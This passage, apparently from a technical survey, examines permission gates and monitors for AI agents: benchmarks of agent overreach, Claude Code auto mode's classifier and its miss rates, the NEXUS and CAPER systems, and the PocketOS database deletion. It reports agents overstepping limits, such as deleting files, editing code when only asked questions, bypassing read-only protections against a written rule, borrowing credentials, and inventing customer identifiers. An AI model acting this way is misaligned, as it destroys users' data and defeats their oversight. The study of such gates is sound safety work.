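*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents exceed their scope when the request is harmless and no attacker is involved. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files, and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production passwords. An agent that deletes all five files completes the task but also destroys the passwords.

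Their benchmark, Overeager-Gen, defines an action op as overeager if

op ∉ A, and either op changes the environment or op reads something in R.

Here A is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and R is a list of sensitive places declared in advance, such as the folder for login keys. Reading an ordinary file without authorisation doesn't count, and neither does a plan that the agent never carries out.

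Each scenario contains traps, which are fixed tests for particular forbidden actions. Before accepting a scenario, the researchers run a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent through it. The cautious agent must trigger fewer traps than the overeager one, which excludes scenarios that cannot distinguish cautious agents from overeager ones. During the real runs, the benchmark records shell commands, the agent's internal tool calls, and the files before and after. It then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict, without using a language model as judge.

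To find out how much a written scope matters, Qu and colleagues prepared 76 scenarios in two versions. The versions were identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the user authorised. They ran both in Claude Code with three different models, with its permission gate off:

| Model inside Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, statement removed |
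|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% therefore comes from Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model made by another company. With Anthropic's own model, the rate rose by 11.9 points. All three differences are statistically significant, but 17.1% is only 13 of 76 runs, and the researchers chose these scenarios by hand. When they also randomly varied the wording, files and other features, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. A written scope helps in some situations, but its average benefit may be small.

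The result also shows a weakness in some safety tests. If a benchmark lists what the agent may do, it measures whether the agent can follow a list, but users seldom supply one.

### SNARE and the choice of agent program

The full Overeager-Gen benchmark, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, showed larger differences between agent programs than between models. *SNARE*, a follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), reached the same conclusion with 10,000 runs covering every combination of four programs and five models. The agent was overeager in 19.51% of these runs. The rate ranged from 4.80% for Google's Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for the open-source program OpenHands with GLM-5. The choice of program explained 56.1% of the variation captured by the paper's statistical model. The choice of AI model explained 20.8%, and particular combinations of the two explained the rest.

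However, the two benchmarks disagree about which program is risky. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model in every case, the overeager rates were:

| Agent program | Overeager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands ranks best in Overeager-Gen and worst in SNARE. Its low rate in Overeager-Gen fits its design, since it asks the user before continuing. SNARE also counts a run as overeager if the agent created or deleted any file that the scenario didn't call for, even if the user wouldn't have minded. An agent that leaves working files behind would score badly under that rule without doing anything dangerous. This probably explains part of the reversal, although the two studies also used different scenarios and settings.

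The 19.51% figure measures how often a tester can provoke overreach, not how often agents overreach in ordinary use. SNARE adds pressure to the prompts or files and focuses much of its testing on the kinds of scenario that have already triggered overreach.

### Questions, borrowed credentials and locked files

Newer models still overreach, in ways that depend heavily on the situation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. They steered the sessions towards three situations and tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in each:

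| Situation | What counted as overreach | Sessions with overreach, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Creating, editing or deleting files | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| A file the task must change is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87 to 94 |

Kimi K3 had the highest rate for questions. In one session, the user asked why the code failed silently instead of stopping, and the model edited three files. The figure of 31 includes edits to comments and notes, which a human reviewer tended to excuse. The rate for borrowed logins may be too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login.

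The locked file shows how P and W can differ. The agent's account often had the right to remove the protection, so the operating system allowed it. It is unclear whether the user would have minded, since a read-only file may be a deliberate safeguard or just a wrong setting. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped triggering the test completely. Kimi K3 still triggered it in 13 of 100 sessions, in one case after acknowledging the rule and deciding to work around it.

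A written rule makes the authorised scope clearer but does not enforce it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a one-page rules file with a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a test service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked all of them. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file helped.

A general rule in the file, meant to limit what agents do, also led one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, to add a requirement that was not part of the tasks, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

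### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Asking the user about each action should settle the question of consent, but people stop reading the prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code approved 93% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with automatic decisions in three tiers:

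1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do calls that match the user's own rules, except rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without a check, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

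The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' outputs, which might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The user's messages are therefore necessary evidence, even though a program has to interpret them.

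However, without the outputs, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up a job name or invented it. For example, the agent might cancel job abc123 when the user never mentioned that name.

The decision has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. Only if it flags the call does the model examine the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, in four groups:

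- destroying data or sending it out, for example by overwriting a repository's history
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- crossing trust boundaries, for example by searching for usable passwords or running code from an outside repository
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing jobs that the agent did not create

A short list of exceptions covers routine cases, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a change. But under the second tier, edits inside the project never reach the classifier, so the rule about questions could not have stopped most of the edits that Kimi K3 made in answer to questions.

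When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the agent delegates, because at that point the classifier can still compare it with what the real user wrote.

A blocked call returns to the agent with a reason, and the agent may try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

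### The error rates

Anthropic published three error rates for the classifier and showed how the second stage changed each of them:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

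The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. A rate of 0.4% is one false block in 250 calls. A long session could easily reach that many calls, but each false block usually requires only a retry.

The 17% miss rate matters most for scope, but it is the least certain of the three figures. It represents about nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the exfiltration tests is much narrower, at about 4% to 7%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

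In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

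This diagnosis fits the difference between P, S and W. A capable model that can see a command can usually tell what it does, since that is largely a matter of fact. But how far a vague request extends depends on what the user had in mind, and a better description of the command doesn't reveal that.

### Newer figures from August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. Users were by then approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do pay attention to some requests.

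In a controlled study, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and people protecting their own data might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study tested whether the classifier detects danger, which was already its strength, not whether it identifies consent correctly.

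Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comes closer to measuring scope violations, but users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work.

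In a third test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. None of the new results replaces the 17% figure, because none comes from a new set of real overeager actions.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

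*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave the target or extent of an action unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. For "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but must leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. Each prompt comes with a full list of what the user authorised, so W is known in this test.

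Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode didn't block the file edits because it doesn't check them. When the usual command for managing jobs was unavailable, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs. It was using another tool that worked, not trying to evade auto mode's checks. Real job queues are rarely stored in an editable project file, so the 36.8% share of unchecked actions partly reflects how the researchers built the test. But many companies keep server settings in project files, where an edit can have the same effect as a command.

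Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases arose in normal work. Their test also covers only one model and the classifier as it was in April 2026. Even so, 70.3% is a high miss rate for calls the classifier did examine, and the classifier also blocked nearly a third of the authorised calls.

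A likely reason is that the classifier cannot tell whether a job belongs to the user. The list of jobs and their owners arrives as tool output, which auto mode removes from the classifier's input. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier selected facts directly, such as the state of a repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. This provides some of the missing information without exposing the classifier to raw tool output.

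### Comparing effects with the request

A gate can also run the command before checking whether the user wanted the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever the project's build file specifies. The command removes temporary files in one project and deletes the source code in another, so a gate that checks only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

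The CAPER system runs each command in a sandbox without network access, much as Cordon does. It then gives a language model the user's request and a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. If the model flags a problem, CAPER restores the earlier state.

In 102 tasks where a script or build file concealed the harm, CAPER let harm through in 7.8%, compared with 35.3% for the best of six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of tasks that had the same request and command but a harmless script. One of the six was auto mode, run with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's classifier, so its result doesn't show how Anthropic's own version would perform. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with CAPER and at least 14.8% with the others.

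Observing an action's effects shows what the action does, but the model must still decide whether the user's request covers those effects. CAPER's sandbox also cannot show what an email or a payment would do outside the sandbox.

### Overreach it catches and requests it passes

Scope is the only one of the five proxies that depends on what the user wanted, so it can catch actions that look harmless by the other four, as with the colleague's draft in the March folder. A perfect scope check would also catch the unauthorised internal changes that a boundary flag misses in the workspace benchmark described earlier. But a gate that blocked every unrequested step would stop an assistant from correcting an obvious typing error, so the gate still needs an estimate of how much initiative the user welcomes.

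Letting users write standing rules only partly reduces the agent's guesswork. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier simulation in which a rule that suited one case did not fit a later one. An employee who allows the assistant to delete old drafts in March may want to keep one in April.

The proxy has the opposite weakness when the user requests the harm. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by telling the agent to make particular calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction came from the system prompt, which a developer normally writes, but allowed all of them when the same instruction came from the user. A gate that treats the user's word as authorisation should do this, but it offers no protection against a user who is mistaken or dishonest. If an employee tells the assistant to send the customer list to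 a competitor, the email is in P, S and W.

For cases like this, Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode. These are actions, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests them. A user with a legitimate reason has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and a determined user can get around the block the same way.

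## Combining the proxies into one decision

Each proxy misses some harms, so a gate usually checks several and combines the results into one decision. The simplest rule blocks a call if any proxy flags it. A second adds the results into a weighted score and blocks calls above a threshold. A third assigns each call a response, such as allowing it, taking a snapshot first, asking a person or refusing.

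### Any proxy or a weighted score

Under the any-proxy rule, a harmful call gets through only if every proxy misses it. The drawback is that false blocks add up. If proxy i wrongly flags a share αᵢ of harmless calls, Ray shows that the combined false-block rate α lies within

max αᵢ ≤ α ≤ min(1, Σ αᵢ).

If a flag from any one proxy blocks a call, five proxies that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless calls will together block between 2% and 10% of them. The rate is 2% when the proxies all flag the same harmless calls and 10% when their false alarms never overlap.

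With a weighted score, one weak warning need not block a call, but a call that raises two serious warnings can still get through. Suppose each of the five proxies adds 0.2 when it fires, and the gate blocks at 0.5. If the office assistant deletes the accounts folder without being asked, the irreversibility and scope proxies fire, the score is 0.4, and the gate allows the call. If the assistant makes a large payment that the employee did request, the irreversibility, external and spending proxies fire, the score is 0.6, and the gate blocks the call.

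Better scoring can avoid such crude errors, but high false-block rates are common. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods on AgentDojo. Its own method, which scores the risk of each call, missed 3.9% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. The other six missed 5.0% to 47.5% of risky cases, and each wrongly flagged more harmless ones than the paper's method did.

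### The frontier between false blocks and misses

Suppose a gate checks only scope and external side effects, and that the proxies fire at these invented rates:

| Proxies that fire | Share of harmful calls | Share of harmless calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Scope only | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| External only | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Neither | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The gate does best if it blocks the rows in order of their ratio. Blocking only the first row misses 50% of harmful calls and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Adding the second row reduces missed harmful calls to 20% but increases blocked harmless calls to 5%. Adding the third gives the any-proxy rule, which misses 5% of harmful calls and blocks 20% of harmless ones.

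A score that weighted external effects more than scope would block the third row before the second. The gate would then miss 35% of harmful calls and block 16% of harmless ones, which is worse on both counts than blocking the first two rows.

Ray states the general result. Let I be the information available before the call, and let roc_I(β) be the lowest false-block rate of any rule that uses I and misses at most a share β of harmful calls. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule blocks calls whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, with a random choice at the threshold if necessary. Once a gate reaches roc_I(β), it can reduce both error rates only with better information, such as a reliable record of who wrote each instruction.

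The judges that Ray tested had to block many ordinary tasks to catch most of the attackers' goals. The test set had 132 short descriptions from AgentDojo, 97 of ordinary user tasks and 35 of attackers' goals. When Ray set the threshold of one model, Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most 10% of the attackers' goals, the model missed 1.0% of them and blocked 78.0% of the ordinary tasks.

With a target miss rate of 5%, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 judges, mainly because of the small sample rather than the judges themselves. The procedure needs at least 19 harmful examples to guarantee that rate, and Ray used only half of the 35 harmful examples to set each threshold.

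### When harmful calls are rare

Neither error rate shows how many of the calls that a gate stops are actually harmful, because that also depends on how common harm is. As an illustration, suppose that 5 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful. Let the gate have a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the two rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode on separate sets of calls. It would then produce these results:

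| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | About 4 | About 1 | 5 |
| Harmless calls | About 40 | About 9,955 | 9,995 |

If p is the share of calls that are harmful, the share of stopped calls that are harmful is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α],

or about 9% here. Eliminating every miss would raise this only to 11%, while cutting the false-block rate to 0.04% would raise it to about half. Five checks with a false-block rate of 0.4% each could stop about 200 harmless calls under the any-proxy rule, if their false alarms never overlapped.

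The best point on the frontier therefore depends on p and on how bad each kind of error is. In the two-proxy example, if 5 calls in 10,000 were harmful, only 2.4% of the calls that triggered both proxies would be harmful. Blocking them all would make sense only if a miss were at least 40 times as bad as a false block. That is plausible for deleting a database, but not for sending a colleague an unnecessary calendar invitation.

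### Choosing among several responses

A gate that can do more than block has cheaper ways to handle doubtful calls. For the office assistant, a designer might use these rules:

| Result of the checks | Response |
|---|---|
| No proxy fires | Allow |
| Only irreversibility fires, and a snapshot would make the change restorable | Take the snapshot, confirm that it exists, then allow |
| The call emails an outsider whom the user did not name | Ask the user |
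| The call sends protected data to someone not entitled to it | Refuse |

Irreversibility determines whether a snapshot is worth taking, while scope determines whether the agent needs to ask the user a question. Combining them into a single score would lose this information, since a risk of 0.6 doesn't indicate whether a snapshot or a question would help.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of refusal. When the agent should revise a call, it receives feedback and plans another step. When it should abandon the task, it must stop calling tools and explain why it cannot comply.

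### How NEXUS combines its checks

NEXUS, the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues, combines rules, a score and several responses. It examines a whole plan before any step runs. For each step, the plan lists the tool, arguments, required permissions, side-effect type and estimated cost, and flags whether the step is irreversible or sensitive. The plan also includes the agent's available permissions, remaining budget and earlier tool outputs. These fields cover roughly all five proxies, although permissions only approximate what the user wanted.

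Nine fixed rules check the plan for:

- missing permissions
- irreversible actions
- access to sensitive data
- network access
- spending beyond the budget
- suspicious patterns
- security changes whose scope is unclear
- wildcards that affect many files or records
- privileged actions driven by untrusted input

Each violation has a severity of low, medium, high or critical. An argument inspector adds violations when it finds passwords, sensitive file paths, sensitive database fields or suspicious web addresses. The inspector helped most with access to sensitive data, where it raised the F1 score from 0.273 to 1.000.

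A statistical model then estimates ρ, the probability that the plan is unsafe. It uses nine features, including the number of steps, their total cost, and whether any step is irreversible or deletes something. Hossain and colleagues adjusted its output so that plans with a score near 0.7 would be unsafe about 70% of the time. NEXUS applies the first row that matches:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
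| At least two critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation and ρ ≥ 0.75 | Block |
| One critical violation and ρ < 0.75 | Ask the user |
| Any high-severity violation | Ask the user |
| Any medium-severity violation | Return the plan for revision |
| No violation above low severity, but ρ ≥ 0.70 | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Allow |

The score can therefore never permit a plan that breaks a critical rule, and an operator can trace each decision to a rule or threshold. But the order oddly sends a plan with a medium violation and a ρ of 0.95 back to the agent, while a plan with no violation and a ρ of 0.72 goes to a person.

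The plan's labels are another weak point if the agent supplies them, because a manipulated agent can mark a deletion as reversible. A gate should therefore take these labels from its own registry of tools.

To choose the thresholds, Hossain and colleagues minimised the average of

λₛuₛ + λₒuₒ + λ_c c.

Here uₛ is 1 if NEXUS allows an unsafe plan, uₒ is 1 if it does not allow a safe one, and c is the penalty for the response: 0 for allowing, 0.1 for revision, 0.3 for asking and 1 for blocking. The weights λ express how much the operator cares about each term. The same thresholds were best under all 25 combinations of weights tested, because on this benchmark the thresholds barely affected which plans NEXUS allowed. The benchmark therefore offers little guidance on how cautious an operator should be.

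### What NEXUS achieved

On 128 synthetic test plans, NEXUS stopped 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones. The rules alone did equally well. Adding the score moved 35 plans from asking to blocking, which raised the share of plans given the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%. That leaves 46 wrong responses, but Hossain and colleagues describe only seven of them, so the 64.1% figure needs some caution.

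With a cutoff of 0.70, the score by itself caught only 37.9% of unsafe plans. When the researchers retrained the same type of model on the same nine features, it caught 94.2%, as many as the rules, so the low figure doesn't show that scoring is a poor way to detect danger. The cutoff probably explains most of the difference.

The synthetic plans came from nine templates, which makes them easier than real work. A harder test used 200 cases that the researchers wrote without matching the vocabulary of the rules:

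| Correct response | Allow | Block | Ask | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (35 cases) | 19 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Block (71) | 6 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Ask (54) | 2 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| Revise (40) | 15 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

NEXUS never requested a revision and sent most doubtful cases to the user. In the table, 97 of its 200 responses (48.5%) are correct, although Hossain and colleagues report 43.5% elsewhere. GPT-4o chose correctly in 55.5% of cases but took about 1.2 seconds per decision, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS. Both systems detected unsafe plans fairly well but had difficulty choosing a response.

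NEXUS also keeps a running record of each session: the sensitive items the agent has seen, the permissions it has gathered, its repeated unsafe attempts and its cumulative cost. In one test session, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then sends the summary to an outside address. The last call breaks no rule on its own, but NEXUS stops it because the record contains the sensitive file. With this record, NEXUS caught the critical step in all 95 unsafe sessions and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless ones. Without it, NEXUS caught none of the critical steps. The researchers wrote the sessions to test this mechanism, so the results confirm that it works but don't show how often it would help in practice.

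### When a block changes the next call

These tests score decisions on prepared plans and sessions. In use, an agent responds when a call is blocked, and its next call may not appear in any recording.

Ray proves that we cannot determine from recordings how well a gate will work in this situation. Suppose each run has two calls, the first call is harmful 10% of the time, and the judge gives every call the same score. If the gate allows the first call, agents A and B both always make a harmless second call. If the gate blocks it, A's second call is still harmless, but B's is harmful half the time.

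Without a gate, the two agents produce identical recordings, so the designer cannot find out which agent they have by collecting more of them. A gate that must prevent all harm has to block the first call for both agents, because the judge cannot tell harmful calls from harmless ones. It can then allow agent A's second call but must block agent B's. On average, it blocks 0.9 harmless calls per run for A and 1.4 for B.

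Ray therefore reran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes, using two judges as gates:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, the gate with the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only with the gate. For the smaller judge, the numbers were 34 and 5. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does, but ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them.

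Recordings are more useful when a gate ends the run after blocking a call. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that such a gate behaves the same on recordings as it does live, since it only cuts the same run short. This is right for detecting the first harmful call, but most of the gates described so far let the agent continue after a block.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests judges for desktop agents on both single actions and full tasks. The best judge classified 79.9% of single actions correctly. It was then used to check an agent's actions on 45 tasks where a tempting shortcut would cause damage, such as deleting all of a user's browsing history instead of only the YouTube entries. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and safe completions stayed at 62.2%.

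In the live runs, the judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that would have succeeded. The agent's reaction to blocks partly explains this disappointing result, but the judge was also much less accurate on actions from these tasks than on single actions overall.

Blocking an action can also prevent harmless work. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that this happened in 55 of 300 guarded runs, mainly because the agent gave up on feasible tasks after a rule fired.

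### Why one check raised task success and another did not

Two studies of customer-service agents reached opposite results on whole tasks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested a language-model verifier on τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used for POLAR. The same model served as both agent and verifier. The verifier checked each proposed action against the company's rules and sent rejected actions back to the agent with a reason. After three rejections in a row, the program ran the last proposal anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs.

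They counted a completion as safe only if the final database was correct and an audit found no violation, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity. The table compares agents without a verifier and with the version that knew the rules:

| Model and domain | All completions | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
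| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. But safe completion stayed below 5% in every reported case, and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The main violation in retail was inventing identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. The 94.1% probably leaves out most violations of this kind, because nearly every completed retail task still contained one. The researchers note that a verifier that reads only text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the database or the model made it up.

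Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used four deterministic checks on airline tasks from the newer τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks the airline's rules. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The checks read the database before each change, and one allows a cancellation only if the fare, booking time, insurance and flight status permit it.

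With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 new runs per condition found almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although nobody repeated that test and the confidence interval for the gain almost reaches zero.

Most of the gain came from the cancellation check. All 161 of its blocks were correct, and it was the only check whose removal reduced success. Only 2 of the baggage check's 42 blocks were correct, which shows why designers should measure each check separately before combining them.

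One reason the studies differ is that the cancellation check read the facts that determine whether a cancellation is allowed, while the verifier in the first study interpreted the rules with the same model that was making the mistakes. When a customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation, agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

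The violations also affected the tasks differently. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so blocking it prevents a failure. If the booking should be left alone, the agent may not need to do anything else. An invented identifier can still lead to the correct final database. Blocking it removes a shortcut, and the agent must then verify the customer properly.

The agents in the first study were also weak. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs without any rejection or tool error and 18.7% of runs with only verifier rejections, so poor recovery from blocks explains only a small part of the failures. The studies also used different measures. Reddy and colleagues counted correct final databases and did not audit successful runs for other violations.

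Their result is unlikely to hold everywhere. They wrote the checks from the airline's policy and tested them on the same set of tasks. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, success changed from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The mixed task rewards Kang and colleagues measured for POLAR fit the same pattern, since blocking an action helps only when it would have spoiled the task.

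### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 shows how the rules for combining proxies can disagree on a real tool call. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that was doing a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

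The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it in a shell command that sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. The volume held the live customer database and its backups.

A gate in front of the shell could have seen the command, the agent's earlier calls and the user's messages. It could not have told from the ID alone that the volume held live data. With only that information, the five proxies would probably have given these results:

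| Proxy | Evidence available to the gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | The word `volumeDelete` in the command, and Railway's documentation, which called the deletion permanent | Fires |
| External side effect | A request to the company's own hosting provider | Does not fire if the provider is inside the trust boundary |
| Spending | No payment or purchase | Does not fire |
| Exfiltration | A Railway token sent to Railway | Does not fire |
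| Scope violation | No request to delete anything, and a token taken from an unrelated file | Fires |

The any-proxy rule would have blocked the call, but the equal-weight score from earlier would have allowed it at 0.4. A gate with several responses could have looked up the volume's name and environment, then included them in a question to the user. A gate that sorted tools by name would have classified the call only as a shell command. One that monitored only Railway's dedicated agent tools would have missed the call, because the agent contacted the service directly.

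The token allowed the agent to delete volumes. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know it had that permission. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that narrower tokens were available but that the company had not made the choice obvious. Crane says that the agent was also given written rules against destructive commands, but that nothing enforced them.

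Accounts of the loss differ mainly because Crane wrote before the recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not say whether it could recover anything newer. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway later confirmed the data was back. Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all the data back, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Abdelwahab also mentions that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, but does not specify which copy Railway restored.

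If the recovery was complete, the deletion was reversible in the strict sense, because Railway had the means and the authority to restore the data. A gate should still have treated it as irreversible. PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help, and Railway's documentation gave no reason to expect that it could recover a volume deleted this way. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same request and asked for help in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

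According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the same request now starts a 48-hour period in which the customer can undo the deletion. A gate could reclassify the call as reversible during that period if somebody would notice the mistake in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but PocketOS's customers still had renters arriving at their counters that Saturday and no record of the bookings.

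## Harms that the proxies miss

A gate can evaluate all five proxies correctly and still allow harm, because none of them measures harm directly. The harms they miss fall into seven classes.

### Damage before the undo

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to change a setting in the company's warehouse software. The assistant saves the old settings first, and the change affects only the company, spends no money and discloses no information. But the software stops printing packing lists, so the warehouse staff stand idle until somebody restores the old settings. As with the clinic's calendar, restoring them exactly does not recover the lost hours.

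If the stoppage costs c euros an hour, the loss is

c × (time to notice + time to restore).

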